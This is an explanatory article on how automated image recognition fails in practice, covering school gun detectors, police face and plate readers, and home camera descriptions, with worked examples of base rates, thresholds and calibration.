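# Real-world failures of automated image recognition and what they show about testing before deployment

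## What does an image recognition system report, and when is the report wrong?

Image recognition is the automatic labelling of what a photograph or video frame shows. Police forces use it to read number plates and look for wanted faces in a crowd, schools use it to check camera footage for guns, and driver-assistance systems use it to find lanes, lorries and pedestrians. Nearly all of it now uses machine learning. Engineers train a model on many images that people have labelled, rather than writing rules for what a gun looks like, and the model then labels new images.

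Those answers can be wrong in two ways. In a false alarm, the system reports something that is not there, and in a missed detection, it fails to report something that is. Neither error does any harm by itself, because further steps, some automatic and some human, lie between the camera and any effect on a person.

### From the camera to an action

The public schools of Baltimore County, Maryland, offer an unusually well-documented example of the whole chain. The district bought a gun detector from Omnilert in 2023. The planned system covered 7,000 cameras in 176 schools (Jones, *Maryland School District to Deploy Omnilert AI Active Shooter Solution*). By late 2025 it had 9,500 cameras, according to The Baltimore Banner, a local newspaper. On the evening of 20 October 2025, one of them filmed a student at Kenwood High School who had been holding a bag of chips.

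The software first takes frames from the camera's video. Omnilert's *AI Gun Detection Technology* describes the detection step as a search for a human body, a simultaneous search for a firearm close to that body, and then a comparison of successive frames to track both. A detector of this type typically marks a region of the frame and gives it a label ("gun") and a confidence score, a number that expresses how strongly the image fits the label. The vendor or the customer sets a threshold, and the system sends an alert only if the score is above it, as happened at Kenwood at 7:04 p.m.

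Omnilert says a designated reviewer at the site should then look at the image and a short clip and either confirm the threat, after which automated steps can notify the police, or dismiss it. At Kenwood, the district's safety staff reviewed the alert and cancelled it by 7:06. Baltimore County Public Schools (2025) stated that under its procedure, a cancelled alert leads to no further police or safety action, and other staff receive alerts only for awareness. But the principal, who was one of those other staff, had not noticed the cancellation and at 7:17 reported the alert to the school's police officer, who called the local precinct. Officers arrived at 7:23 and drew their guns on the student.

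School officials said at the time that the software had worked as intended. That is defensible if the software's job is to send doubtful images to a reviewer, but plainly untrue if its job is to determine whether a gun is present. In much of the public argument about such incidents, each side is judging a different step in the process.

### Five kinds of system

Recognition systems differ in what they put out, and so in what a wrong output looks like.

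- A classifier gives a whole image, or a marked part of it, one label from a fixed list. A wildlife camera that files each photograph under "deer", "fox" or "bear" is a classifier. The fixed list is its label set.
- A detector marks where in the image an object is and labels it. One frame can yield several marked objects or none. The Kenwood system is a detector.
- A plate reader finds a number plate, transcribes the characters, and usually compares the result with a list of wanted plates, which police call a hotlist. One wrong character can turn one car into another.
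- A face matcher turns a face into a string of numbers (a template) and measures how similar that template is to others on file.
- A vision-language model takes an image, often with a written question, and answers in free text, as in home cameras that describe who is at the door. No label set limits what it can put out, and the sentence normally reaches the user without any score, which leaves no obvious place for a threshold.

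Police use face matching in two ways. In a retrospective search, an officer submits a still photograph after the event and gets back a candidate list of the faces on file that most resemble it. In live use, the system compares every face that passes a street camera with a watchlist and raises an alert on a likely match. Reuters' *On London's streets, facial recognition tests the balance between security and liberty* (2026) put the London police watchlist at about 17,000 people.

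Scores from different systems can mean different things. In the spam filter example from Google's online machine learning course, a score of 0.75 means a 75% likelihood that the email is spam (whether real scores can be read this way is a separate problem). A face matcher's score measures similarity. The Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology, which briefs the UK Parliament, gives 0.6 as a threshold in some police systems, but this does not mean a 60% chance of having the right person.

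### Counting the errors

Suppose a gun detector processes 10,000 images, 10 of which show a gun. The figures below are invented, but the proportions are plausible.

| | Gun in the image | No gun in the image | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 9 | 100 | 109 |
| No alert | 1 | 9,890 | 9,891 |
| Total | 10 | 9,990 | 10,000 |

Four quantities come out of this table:

- The base rate is how often the target occurs at all: 10 in 10,000, or 0.1%.
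- Recall is the share of real targets that the system reports: 9 of 10, or 90%.
- The false alarm rate is the share of harmless images that set off an alert: 100 of 9,990, or about 1%.
- Precision is the share of alerts that are right: 9 of 109, or about 8%.

So a detector that finds nine guns in ten, and is wrong about only one harmless image in a hundred, still produces alerts of which eleven in twelve are false. Harmless images are so common that 1% of them swamps 90% of the guns. With recall $r$, false alarm rate $f$ and base rate $b$,

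$$\text{precision} = \frac{r\,b}{r\,b + f\,(1-b)}.$$

If guns were ten times as common, the same detector's precision would rise from 8% to about 48%. A precision figure from one site therefore doesn't apply to a site with a different base rate.

Plain accuracy, the share of all images that the system handles correctly, is misleading here. The detector in the table scores 99.0%, but a system that never reported anything would score 99.9%. Google's course therefore advises developers to avoid accuracy when one class is much rarer than the other.

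It is often unclear which of these fractions a published figure represents. Big Brother Watch, a British group that campaigns against police face recognition, cites a deployment at Oxford Circus in London in February 2020, where the system scanned 8,600 faces and produced seven false alerts and one genuine one. The false alerts were 0.08% of the faces scanned and 87.5% of the alerts. The College of Policing's *Key performance metrics* (2022), the official guidance for forces in England and Wales, defines the false alert rate as a share of everyone who passes the camera and suggests that it should be 0.1% or less in most scenarios. The Oxford Circus deployment would have met that standard even though seven of its eight alerts were wrong. The per-face rate is useful to a passer-by who wonders how likely a false match is, but an officer who has just received an alert needs the precision.

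London's figures have since improved on both counts. The Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025) reported ten false alerts from more than three million faces in the year to September 2025. (A later police statement gives twelve for "last year".) Deployment records cited by South West Londoner, a local news site, put the rate of false alerts at 0.56% in 2025, down from 87.5% in 2020. These must be shares of alerts, since a per-face rate of 0.56% would mean thousands of false alerts. The formula shows how precision could rise so far, as false alerts became much rarer and true ones apparently more common. At Oxford Circus, false alerts ran at about 1 in 1,200 faces and true ones at 1 in 8,600. In the later period, false alerts ran at about 1 in 300,000 faces, and the deployments led to 962 arrests, or roughly one for every 3,000 faces.

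None of these figures gives the recall. The records don't include wanted people who walk past without setting off an alert, so a system with ten false alerts in three million could be finding nearly everyone on the watchlist who passes the camera, or half of them. The College of Policing notes that a force can measure recall only by putting known people, such as its own staff, on a special watchlist and having them walk past the camera.

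In Baltimore County, the state's inspector general for education found that fewer than 1% of the thousands of alerts since 2023 had required a call to the police. That percentage isn't quite the system's precision, because staff could have had reason to cancel an alert about a real gun, such as one on a police officer's belt. The figures also don't include the number of guns that passed the 9,500 cameras without an alert.

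### Moving the threshold

Lowering the threshold makes the system report more real targets and more harmless things that resemble them, while raising it makes the system report fewer of both. The tradeoff varies greatly between settings, as a British test of a face matcher shows.

The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) tested the software behind face searches on the UK's Police National Database. The laboratory, Britain's national measurement institute, used photographs of 401 recruited people and a reference set of about 180,000 custody images. It ran 3,513 searches in which the person's face was in the reference set and 3,914 in which it was not.

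| Threshold | Misses per 1,000 searches for a person on file | False results per 1,000 searches for a person not on file |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 81 | 0 |
| 0.85 | 26 | 2 |
| 0.80 | 10 | 27 |
| 0.75 | 5 | 131 |
| 0.70 | 2 | 326 |

Lowering the threshold from 0.90 to 0.85 prevents 55 misses per thousand searches and adds 2 false results. Lowering it from 0.75 to 0.70 prevents only 3 misses per thousand and adds 195 false results. With no threshold, the right face ranked first in 3,510 of the 3,513 searches, or 99.9%, a figure a vendor could truthfully advertise. But without a threshold the software returns candidates for every search, so when the person isn't on file, every candidate is wrong.

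These photographs were also fairly good, sharp and with the whole face in view. The laboratory warns that image quality varies in police use, so a force may have to adjust the threshold.

The trade-off exists because the scores of right and wrong matches overlap. The test group included a pair of identical twins. The software never picked one twin in place of the other, but when it compared photographs of the two, the scores fell within the usual range for two photographs of the same person. A threshold high enough to reject those scores would also reject many correct matches. Only a better model or better images can reduce the overlap, since the threshold just sets which scores count as matches.

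Live cameras show the same pattern at a lower level of performance. *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026), by the National Physical Laboratory, used video from five street deployments in London and Cardiff, in which recruited people walked past the cameras about 4,000 times. At a threshold of 45 (this product uses a different scoring scale), the software recognised 93.8% of the walkers and raised 48 false alerts. At 63, it recognised 83.1% and raised no false alerts. Avoiding all false alerts in such a test therefore means missing about one wanted person in six. The test watchlist was ten times as long as a large operational one, and shorter lists produce fewer false alerts.

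No setting is right for every use. Google's course recommends favouring recall when a miss does more harm than a false alarm. A school that fears a shooting has good reason to accept many false alarms, provided that somebody reliably stops them before armed officers arrive.

### Three kinds of error

News reports tend to call anything that goes wrong around a camera an "AI error". The term covers at least three different problems, which need different tests.

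Sometimes the recogniser misreads the image. The Kenwood incident began this way, although accounts differ on what caused the error. A company spokesperson blamed the lighting on the chip bag and other problems with the image, whereas the inspector general's report attributed the alert to the position and angle of the student's hand. In both accounts, there was no gun. Testing the system on images with known answers can catch misreadings if the test includes the kinds of images that cause them.

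In other cases the recogniser reads the image correctly, but the data it is matched against are wrong. For example, a plate reader might transcribe a plate correctly while the hotlist still shows the car as stolen a month after its owner got it back. The police could then stop an innocent driver. Testing the camera would not have predicted this, because the error was in the list, which would have needed its own test.

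Finally, people can misuse a correct output. A retrospective face search without a threshold returns only the most similar faces on file, so an investigator who treats the top candidate as an identification is concluding more than the output supports. Testing the software on images with known answers does little to catch this mistake, because a test would have to include the people who receive the output.

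One incident can combine several of these. At Kenwood, the system misread an image and reviewers corrected the error, but the response went ahead anyway. In London, South West Londoner reports, officers held a man named Thompson for 30 minutes after a false face match and threatened him with arrest, although he had shown them several identity documents. The software was responsible for the false match but not for the length of the stop. Observers can also see an error where there is none. Reuters watched officers in London stop a man after an alert, question him briefly and let him go, which would look like a false match to a bystander. Police later said that the alert concerned court-imposed restrictions, not an arrest warrant.

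Sorting a case into these kinds requires evidence about the image, the output, the list, and who saw what and when. Few newspaper stories have all of that, so the following sections mainly use cases with an official investigation, published data or first-hand documents, and rely on established news reporting for the rest. This selection leaves out most missed detections that nobody noticed, because investigations usually follow visible harm. It also excludes deliberate attacks on recognisers, such as printed patterns designed to hide a person from a detector, and covers only failures that nobody was trying to cause.

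## Why would a camera report a bear, a tornado or a burning house that is not there?

Home security cameras are a good place to look for misread images, because no reviewer sees the output before the owner does. These cameras used to send alerts like "person detected", chosen from a short list of labels. Since 2024, several makers have added vision-language models, which describe the scene in a sentence. Google, in *Your smart home is getting smarter, with help from Gemini*, described its version as a step up from recognising "a narrow set of specific things" such as motion, people and packages. With a wider vocabulary, a camera can also make many more kinds of mistakes.

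### What the cameras reported

Kristi Buckley's Wyze camera alerted her that her neighbour's house in Houston was on fire, but the video showed the red brake lights of the neighbour's car in the dark. She said in *Are Those Brake Lights or a House on Fire?*, a Wall Street Journal article from May 2026 republished by Hindustan Times, that the false fire alerts kept coming and that a reflection in her window had since set off a tornado warning.

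The table adds other owners' cases from that article, from Digital Camera World's *Ring camera's A.I. is fooled by these very normal types of wildlife* and *Ring cameras have 30 days free AI commentary*, and from Android Authority's *People think Google Home's latest feature might be in need of an exorcism* (2025).

| Product | Reported | Actually there | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wyze | A house on fire | Brake lights | Hindustan Times |
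| Wyze | A tornado | A funnel-shaped reflection in a window | Hindustan Times |
| Ring | A "dark-colored bear" | A fat raccoon | Hindustan Times |
| Blink | A brown bear in the yard | The owner, sweeping in brown clothes | Hindustan Times |
| Blink | A person at the glass door | The reflection of the owner's niece, indoors | Hindustan Times |
| Ring | A skunk | A European badger | Digital Camera World |
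| Ring | A person with a tumbler | A person with a pushchair | Digital Camera World |
| Google Home | Raccoons | Cats | Android Authority |
| Google Home | A person moving in the room | The lights of a passing car | Android Authority |

The evidence for most of these cases is the owner's account, and for the Google cases it is posts by Reddit users. People share the alerts that amused or frightened them, so a collection like this can't show how common the errors are. Buckley likes her camera, which has correctly identified a blue jay. Several Google users praised the accuracy of their summaries, one because they had named the make and model of some of the cars that came and went.

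The causes probably differ from row to row. The niece's reflection did look like a person, but the system got her location wrong. The tumbler may not be a recognition error. The reviewer later found a description of a pushchair attached to a clip of a man looking at his phone, and suspected that captions were being attached to the wrong videos. If so, testing the model on its own would not have revealed the problem.

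Some of the Google reports are harder to trace to anything in the picture. One user received a summary describing somebody walking into the living room, sitting in a recliner and returning in the evening, but he said nobody had been home that day. Others told Android Authority's reporters or fellow Reddit users about invented details, including a woman named Sarah in a summary of one user's day and a visit by a friend, David, who had supposedly vacuumed the living room. These came from Home Brief and related assistant features, which condense a day's events into a short account where a name may not correspond to anything in the images.

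Free text also makes missed detections hard to define. When a Blink customer in Maine stood on his porch in a horror-film clown mask, the alert accurately described a person standing there and looking around, but it left out the mask, the one detail the owner would have wanted to know. Testers can count how often a system misses each item in a fixed set of labels, but before they can count what a free-text description missed, someone has to decide what it should have mentioned.

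### Earlier errors and the repairs

Cameras and photo software made similar mistakes well before they could produce sentences. In October 2020, the Scottish football club Inverness Caledonian Thistle streamed a home match against Ayr United for supporters who could not attend because of Covid rules. An unmanned camera from Pixellot was supposed to follow the light-coloured ball. According to the Inverness Courier's *Inverness Caley Thistle fans puzzled after unmanned camera followed linesman's head*, it kept turning to a linesman's bald head in the autumn sun, and viewers missed the build-up to Ayr's goal. The league admitted to "a few brief instances", but one viewer complained of seeing the ball for only half the match.

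Pixellot promised an improvement for the next game, according to STV News' *Camera confuses linesman's bald head for ball during match* (2020). The company didn't say what it would change, so a good broadcast the following week could have been due to a better tracker, a cloudier afternoon or a linesman who wasn't bald.

An error in Google Photos, an app that sorts users' pictures by what they show, is much better documented. In June 2015, soon after the app's launch, the software developer Jacky Alciné found that it had filed photographs of him and a friend, both Black, under "Gorillas". A senior Google engineer replied within about two hours and asked for permission to examine his data, according to CBS News' *Google apologizes for mis-tagging photos of African Americans*. In The New York Times' *Google's Photo App Still Can't Find Gorillas. And Neither Can Apple's* (2023), two former Google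 employees said the error occurred because the training images included too few Black people and the company had asked too few of its staff to try the feature before release.

Google responded by stopping the app from using the label. In 2018, Wired magazine tested the app with 40,000 animal images (the AI Incident Database, a public archive of such cases, keeps accounts of the test). Searches for pandas and poodles worked, but searches for "gorilla", "chimp", "chimpanzee" and "monkey" returned nothing. Google confirmed to Wired that it was blocking those words. Five years later, reporters from The New York Times searched a collection of 44 images and still could not find a gorilla. They couldn't find a baboon either, although Wired had, so Google may have widened the block. Apple's photo app had the same limitation.

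The fix had kept the app from applying the offensive label for eight years, but it also made the app miss every real gorilla. A Google spokesman said the benefit of the label didn't outweigh the risk of harm, and Margaret Mitchell, who co-founded Google's Ethical AI group and worked with the Photos team, agreed with removing it "at least for a while". That seems right to me, since few people need to search for gorillas. But the block also hides any evidence of whether the underlying model still confuses people with apes.

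Later cases suggest that the problem went beyond the label "gorilla", since blocking that word could not have prevented them. A former employee told The New York Times that a Nest home camera mistook some Black people for animals during internal testing, and that Google corrected this before customers had the product. AlgorithmWatch's *Image classification algorithms at Apple, Google still push racist tropes* reports that in 2020 a Google image service labelled a dark-skinned hand holding a thermometer as "gun".

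In 2021, Facebook asked people who had watched a newspaper's video of Black men whether they wanted to keep seeing videos about primates. Michigan Public's *Facebook Apologizes After Its AI Labels Black Men As 'Primates'* (2021) reported that the company apologised, switched off the topic recommendation feature and began to look for the cause. By then the video had been online for more than a year. Switching off the feature stopped the prompts but, like Google's block, did not show whether the model had improved.

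### How a forced choice turns into 94%

Many of these false reports looked certain to the people who received them, partly because of how a classifier produces its confidence score.

Take a classifier whose label set contains only "skunk", "raccoon" and "cat", and give it a photograph of a badger. It first computes a raw score for each label, say 6, 3 and 2. A formula called softmax then converts the raw scores $z$ into positive numbers that add up to 1:

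$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}.$$

Here $e^6$ is about 403, $e^3$ about 20 and $e^2$ about 7, for a total of about 431. Skunk gets 403/431, or 0.94, and the other two labels share the remaining 0.06. The correct answer gets nothing because it isn't on the list. The 0.94 means skunk fits far better than raccoon or cat, but people can easily misread it as a 94% chance that the animal is a skunk.

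Softmax also discards information that might have warned the user. Subtracting 5 from every raw score, which makes them 1, −2 and −3, leaves skunk's 0.94 unchanged, because softmax uses only the differences between the raw scores. An animal that fits "skunk" very well can therefore get the same final score as one that fits nothing on the list well but fits "skunk" least badly.

If we add "badger" to the list with a raw score of 9, badger gets 0.95 and skunk drops to 0.05, although neither the photograph nor the raw score for skunk has changed.

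Ring's camera works somewhat differently, because its descriptions come from generative AI, as BGR's *Your Ring Camera Has An AI Description Feature (And It's Pretty Creepy)* notes. A model of that type can in principle write "badger". It typically builds a sentence one word or part of a word at a time, and at each step it uses softmax to give each one in its vocabulary a probability. This rules out no word, but makes some much more likely than others. The writer for Digital Camera World suspected that Ring's training favoured the animals of American back yards, though he called this a theory and had asked Ring for comment. His theory would fit the output, but a striped face in poor light might be enough to explain it.

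### Scores that are too high

A system is well calibrated if its scores match its success rate, so that it is right about 80% of the time when its score is 0.8. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss, Sun and Weinberger, 2017) compared the calibration of a small network of a 1990s design and a 110-layer network on CIFAR-100, a standard collection of tiny photographs in 100 classes. The older network got about 55% of the images right, and its average score was close to that. The newer one got about 69% right, but its average score was well above that.

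To measure the gap, the researchers sorted the outputs into bins by score and compared the average score in each bin with the share of right answers:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|,$$

where $B_m$ is the set of outputs in bin $m$ and $n$ is the number of all outputs. For the 110-layer network, this expected calibration error was about 16.5 percentage points.

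The usual training method encourages confident mistakes. It penalises the network by $-\log p$, where $p$ is the score of the correct label. The penalty keeps shrinking as $p$ moves from 0.9 to 0.99 to 0.999, so a network that already labels every training image correctly can still reduce it by spreading its raw scores further apart. Its scores stay just as extreme on new images, including those it labels wrongly.

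Guo and colleagues also found a simple fix, called temperature scaling, which divides all raw scores by one number before applying softmax. Developers choose the number using a separate set of labelled images. This cut the error of the 110-layer network to about 1.3 points. With a divisor of 2, the skunk's score in the example falls from 0.94 to 0.74. However, the label is still "skunk", and the developers would have chosen the divisor using pictures of skunks, raccoons and cats.

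That limitation matters for a garden camera. In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Fertig, Ren and colleagues (2019) tested models under increasing distribution shift, meaning a growing difference between the images used in development and those met in use. Calibration got worse as the shift increased, even for models that were well calibrated on ordinary test images. But overconfidence isn't an inevitable result of progress, and the 2017 figures describe the networks of that time. In *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Minderer, Djolonga, Romijnders and colleagues (2021) found that some of the most accurate newer designs were also among the best calibrated.

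Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2019) identified a more basic problem in *Why ReLU Networks Yield High-Confidence Predictions Far Away From the Training Data*. ReLU networks, a very common type of neural network, divide the space of possible inputs into regions and compute their raw scores by a linear formula within each region. An input moved far enough from the training data in a fixed direction ends up in a region that extends forever. There, the differences between the raw scores almost always keep growing with distance, so softmax gives one class a score that approaches 1. Doubling the raw scores in the example to 12, 6 and 4 raises the skunk score from 0.94 to 0.997.

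A very strange input can get a higher score than a typical image of a skunk. The proof of this concerns inputs of unlimited size, so it does not directly apply to a home camera, whose pixel values have a maximum. But the researchers also found high scores on images of limited size, including noise patterns they had adjusted to produce such scores. They proposed training networks to give low scores on this noise, which helped on the inputs they tested but did not remove the problem everywhere.

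### When the background decides

A network learns whatever features help it label the training images, and those may include an object's surroundings. If nearly all the cows in the training photographs stand on grass, the network uses grass as evidence of a cow.

In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) measured how much less accurate an image classifier is at locations that were not in its training data. They used about 58,000 photographs from 20 automatic wildlife cameras in the American Southwest and trained the classifier on images from some of the locations. They then tested it on new images from those locations and on images from other locations, with the same species in both tests. The error rate was about 19% at the familiar locations and 41% at the new ones.

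Cropping each picture to the animal reduced both error rates, to about 8% and 20%. The background was therefore part of the problem, but the error rate at new locations was still more than twice as high as at familiar ones. Cropping doesn't remove differences in lighting, distance and camera angle between locations.

In *The Elephant in the Room*, Rosenfeld, Zemel and Tsotsos (2018) added objects to scenes where they didn't belong, for example by pasting an elephant into a photograph of a living room and moving it around. In many positions the detector missed the elephant, and in one it labelled the elephant a chair. The elephant also changed the results for objects it didn't touch. The detector stopped reporting a cup and some books, and relabelled a chair as a couch. Pasted objects have unnatural edges and lighting, so the experiment doesn't measure how often this happens in real rooms,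 but it shows that a detector's label for one object can depend on pixels elsewhere in the frame.

Every home camera is in a new location in Beery's sense. Buckley's camera points through a living room window at night, which adds reflections and glare. It is unknown whether the background caused her false fire alerts, because finding out would require a test that changed the scene but kept the brake lights the same.

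### The pull of the usual

Modern vision-language models are trained on far more images than the networks of 2018, and they work much better in unfamiliar places. But they have also learned from enormous amounts of text which things usually go together, and those associations can override what the image shows.

In *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (2023), Li, Du, Zhou and colleagues asked such models yes-or-no questions like "Is there a fork in this picture?" Half of the questions were about objects that weren't there. When the researchers picked the absent objects at random, one of the better models, InstructBLIP, answered nearly 90% of the questions correctly. When they picked objects that often appear with what was in the picture, it answered fewer than 75% correctly. The model was more likely to report a fork if the picture showed a table with plates, whether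 or not a fork was there.

Vo, Nguyen, Taesiri and colleagues (2025) tested stronger models with altered versions of familiar images in *Vision Language Models are Biased*. They added a fourth stripe to an Adidas-like logo, gave animals an extra leg, and asked the models to count. The models, which included Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3, got about 17% of the counts right on average and typically gave the number for the normal version. Removing the background raised accuracy by 21 percentage points, so backgrounds were still contributing to errors seven years after the elephant experiment. Newer models have since replaced all of those tested and may well do better. The images were also designed to mislead, so 17% is a poor estimate of how accurate the models would be on doorbell camera footage.

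A bias toward common things can still produce false tornado alerts, even though tornadoes are rare, because what counts as common depends on the training data. People photograph and caption house fires, bears and tornadoes because they are remarkable, but hardly anybody publishes a picture of brake lights on a neighbour's wall with a caption saying what they are. In the training data, a red glow beside a dark house may therefore mean fire far more often than it does on a Houston street. This would explain why so many of the false alerts are about dramatic things, but no maker has published the data needed to confirm it.

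Giving a single, detailed description also makes an alert seem more certain. Ring's alert described a dark-coloured bear walking on a paved area. The animal was dark and the area was presumably paved, and these correct details made "bear" more believable. Tauf Chowdhury, who received the alert, doubted that it was a bear but worried that it might be a person of similar proportions. A list of possibilities that included a raccoon would have been more useful to him.

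### "Usually accurate" and "improving"

Dave Crosby, a co-founder of Wyze, told the reporter for the Hindustan Times article that the descriptions are usually accurate and are improving with users' responses. A Ring spokesman said that descriptions may occasionally be imprecise and that the company refines its model with customers' input. Neither gave an error rate.

The claim that the descriptions are "usually accurate" is probably true, but the alerts that matter most can still be mostly false. Suppose a million cameras each write 20 descriptions a day, and one description in 10,000 wrongly mentions a fire. These numbers are invented, and the error rate is generous to the makers. The cameras would write 7.3 billion descriptions a year, including 730,000 false fire alerts. If 1,000 of the homes had a real fire in view and the cameras reported every one, only about 0.14% of fire alerts would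 be correct. The makers could truthfully advertise that 99.99% of descriptions are free of false fires, but an owner who got a fire alert would have to assume it was wrong.

The evidence for improvement is better. Users complained in October 2025 about misidentified animals, and Google (2026) lists several relevant changes in the release notes for its Home app. In November 2025, Google stopped generating descriptions for events in which the camera had detected only motion. In December, it announced improvements in telling cats from dogs at a distance and identifying animals' colours in poor light. In June 2026, it let owners enter the names and types of their pets to reduce misidentifications. *Google's latest Gemini for Home update brings big improvements to voice assistant* (McNeal, 2026) reported further work on familiar faces and sounds later that month.

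Google does respond to complaints, but its release notes include no measurements, such as how often the cameras confused cats with dogs before and after the change. Entering a pet's details could also replace old errors with new ones. Once Fido's details are in the system, it may be more likely to report Fido in the kitchen when a neighbour's dog gets in.

User feedback also misses some errors. Google's *Learn about Gemini for Home camera features* explains that users can give each description a thumbs up or down. These ratings work well for frequent mistakes that owners notice, such as a cat reported as a raccoon, but poorly for rare scenes, such as a funnel-shaped reflection in a window, because few users encounter them. They work even less well for missed detections, because an event that the camera never recorded has no description to rate, although Google does let users report a familiar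 face that the system missed. Buckley's false fires kept recurring, so in at least one case use alone hadn't solved the problem.

The consequences of an error are also changing. Since May 2026, owners of Google's cameras have been able to make other devices in the home react to an event that they describe. Google's examples include "Raccoon near trash bin", and it advises users to name only things that the camera can clearly see. An owner who gets a false alert can watch the clip and ignore it, but an automation acts before anyone has looked.

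### Letting a system answer "unknown"

The obvious remedy is to let the system decline to answer, most simply by reporting "unknown" when the softmax score falls below a threshold. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2017) showed in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* that this works better than chance, because unfamiliar images tend to get somewhat lower scores than familiar ones. However, a threshold of 0.9 would not have caught the badger, which scored 0.94.

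Other methods use the information that softmax discards. *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (Liu, Wang, Owens and Li, 2020) proposes measuring the total size of the raw scores, $\log \sum_j e^{z_j}$. This is about 6.1 for an image with raw scores of 6, 3 and 2, and about 1.1 for an image with scores of 1, −2 and −3, although softmax gives the top class 0.94 in both cases. A threshold between the two values would accept the first image and reject the second. Further methods measure how far an image lies from the training examples in the network's internal representation, or train the network to give low scores to a large collection of miscellaneous images.

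How well these methods work depends mainly on how much the unknown object differs from the classes the system was trained on. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) compared dozens of them. Its main measure was the chance that a method ranks a random image from a known class as more familiar than a random image from an unknown one, so guessing gives 50%. For a standard network trained on 1,000 classes, the softmax score reached about 85% when the unknown images were very different from the known classes, and one of the best newer methods reached about 96%. When the unknown images resembled the known classes, the figures were about 76% and 78%. Several years of research had therefore brought little improvement on the harder case, which includes a badger shown to a system trained to recognize skunks but not badgers.

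Vision-language models can write "I can't tell what this is", but they don't reliably do so. In *Unsolvable Problem Detection*, Miyai, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) gave such models multiple-choice questions about images and removed the correct option, so that, as with the badger, no available answer was right. Many models that did well on the original questions picked one of the wrong options anyway. Adding a "none of the above" option or an instruction to watch for unanswerable questions helped some models more than others. These results are for 2024 models and don't carry over directly to the ones in current cameras, whose makers have published no comparable figures.

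A stricter threshold also turns some correct answers into "unknown", and an owner who pays for detailed descriptions may not want many of those. As a compromise, wildlife researchers often use software that reports a broader group when it can't identify the species with enough confidence. "Animal" would have been correct for the badger, the raccoon and the cats, but still wrong for the woman in brown sweeping her yard. To avoid that error, the system would have needed to assign low confidence to "animal" as well.

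## How can an accurate plate or face reader still match the wrong car or person?

Unlike a home camera that only describes a scene, plate and face readers compare images with a list of wanted cars or people, so their alerts depend on the list as well as the image. A reader that rarely makes mistakes can therefore produce alerts that are mostly wrong, and a correct reading can still lead police to an innocent driver. Roseville, a city in northern California, has published figures on the first problem.

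### The misreads in Roseville

Since 2021, Roseville has used plate readers from Flock Safety, which also supplies about 6,000 other US communities, according to TechSpot. The Roseville Police Department reviewed 1,427 alerts from 2023 and 2024 about stolen cars and cars linked to felonies. The software had misread the plate in 1,011 of them (71%) and made a correct match in the other 416.

The news site Business Insider obtained the department's records, and other outlets have reported its findings. The software read a 9 as an 8, a 3 as a 2 and a 1 as a 4, according to Red Banyan's *Did Flock misread license plates in 71% of police alerts?*, an analysis by a public relations agency. It misread one resident's plate at least six times, and a dispatch supervisor wrote that staff had memorised the plate. In April 2025, another supervisor told Flock that 16 of the 17 plates flagged the previous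 week were wrong. The cameras also missed some cars. Carscoops reports that a Flock product manager told the department he was "writing code as we speak" and that the company was working on a way to detect such misses automatically.

In Jalopnik's *Flock Cameras In This California Town Are Only Getting License Plates Right*, Flock replied that Roseville had asked for a "particularly unique deployment". The cameras photograph only the backs of cars, use older hardware, and are higher and farther from the traffic than the company recommends.

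The city says it chose the rear view to avoid photographing people's faces. It does not dispute the misreads but says none led to a stop or an arrest. A dispatcher first compares the photograph with the listed plate and asks the agency that listed the car whether it is still wanted. An officer must then read the physical plate before stopping anyone. The department also says the 71% applies to automatic alerts, not to officers' own searches of the records, and that the cameras have helped solve crimes.

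Flock's explanation is plausible, since a distant camera captures fewer pixels for each character. But as Jalopnik points out, Flock installs and maintains its own equipment, so it could have moved or replaced the cameras during the years Roseville complained. The department is right that the 71% doesn't apply to searches, but an officer who searches for a full plate number can still miss a photograph if the software misread the plate.

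### What 96% accuracy measures

Flock has claimed accuracy of anywhere between 93% and 99% at various times. One of its figures is 96%, which Red Banyan interprets as the share of individual characters that the software reads correctly. If so, and if errors on different characters are independent, the chance of reading all seven characters on a plate correctly is

$$0.96^7 \approx 0.75.$$

One plate in four would then have at least one wrong character.

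Errors in reading a plate's characters are probably not independent, because blur or a tree branch usually affects several characters at once. A hundred plates with seven characters each have 700 characters, of which 28 would be wrong at 96% accuracy. If each error fell on a different plate, 72 plates would be entirely correct. If all 28 errors fell on just four plates, 96 would be entirely correct. The same accuracy per character can therefore mean that anywhere from 72% to 96% of plates are read correctly.

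Flock has also said in a lawsuit that its cameras accurately capture 93 of every 100 plates. Red Banyan notes that the company has never publicly reconciled this with the 96%. The two figures could both be true if the seven bad plates had four wrong characters each on average, but they could equally come from different tests. Sources also disagree about what the 96% measures. APH Networks' *Flock’s AI Cameras May Have Misread Over 70% of License Plates* describes it as accuracy in counting vehicles, in which case police could not use it to judge how well the cameras read plates.

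Flock Safety says the software does not send low-confidence reads to users. Leaving those reads out of the calculation would make the accuracy look better, but the software still misses a wanted car if it withholds the read.

Flock also claims that police flag only nine in every million alerts as inaccurate, a figure that the trade magazine Security Management could not verify. At that rate, Roseville's 1,011 misreads would correspond to about 112 million alerts. The most likely explanation is that the figure measures how often officers report bad alerts to Flock, which they seldom do.

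### Why most alerts can be wrong when most reads are right

The 71% is the share of alerts that were misreads, not the share of all plates that the cameras misread. An alert occurs only when the number the camera reads is on the hotlist. Very few cars are listed, so few correct reads cause alerts, and a misread causes one only if the wrong number happens to belong to a listed car. Alerts are therefore a tiny and unusual share of all reads.

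Suppose that one passing car in 100,000 is wanted, and that the system catches 95% of wanted cars and mistakes one in 43,000 of the others for a wanted one. These figures are assumptions, not measurements from Roseville. For ten million passing cars, they give the following result.

| | Cars passing | Alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Wanted | 100 | 95 |
| Not wanted | 9,999,900 | 233 |
| Total | 10,000,000 | 328 |

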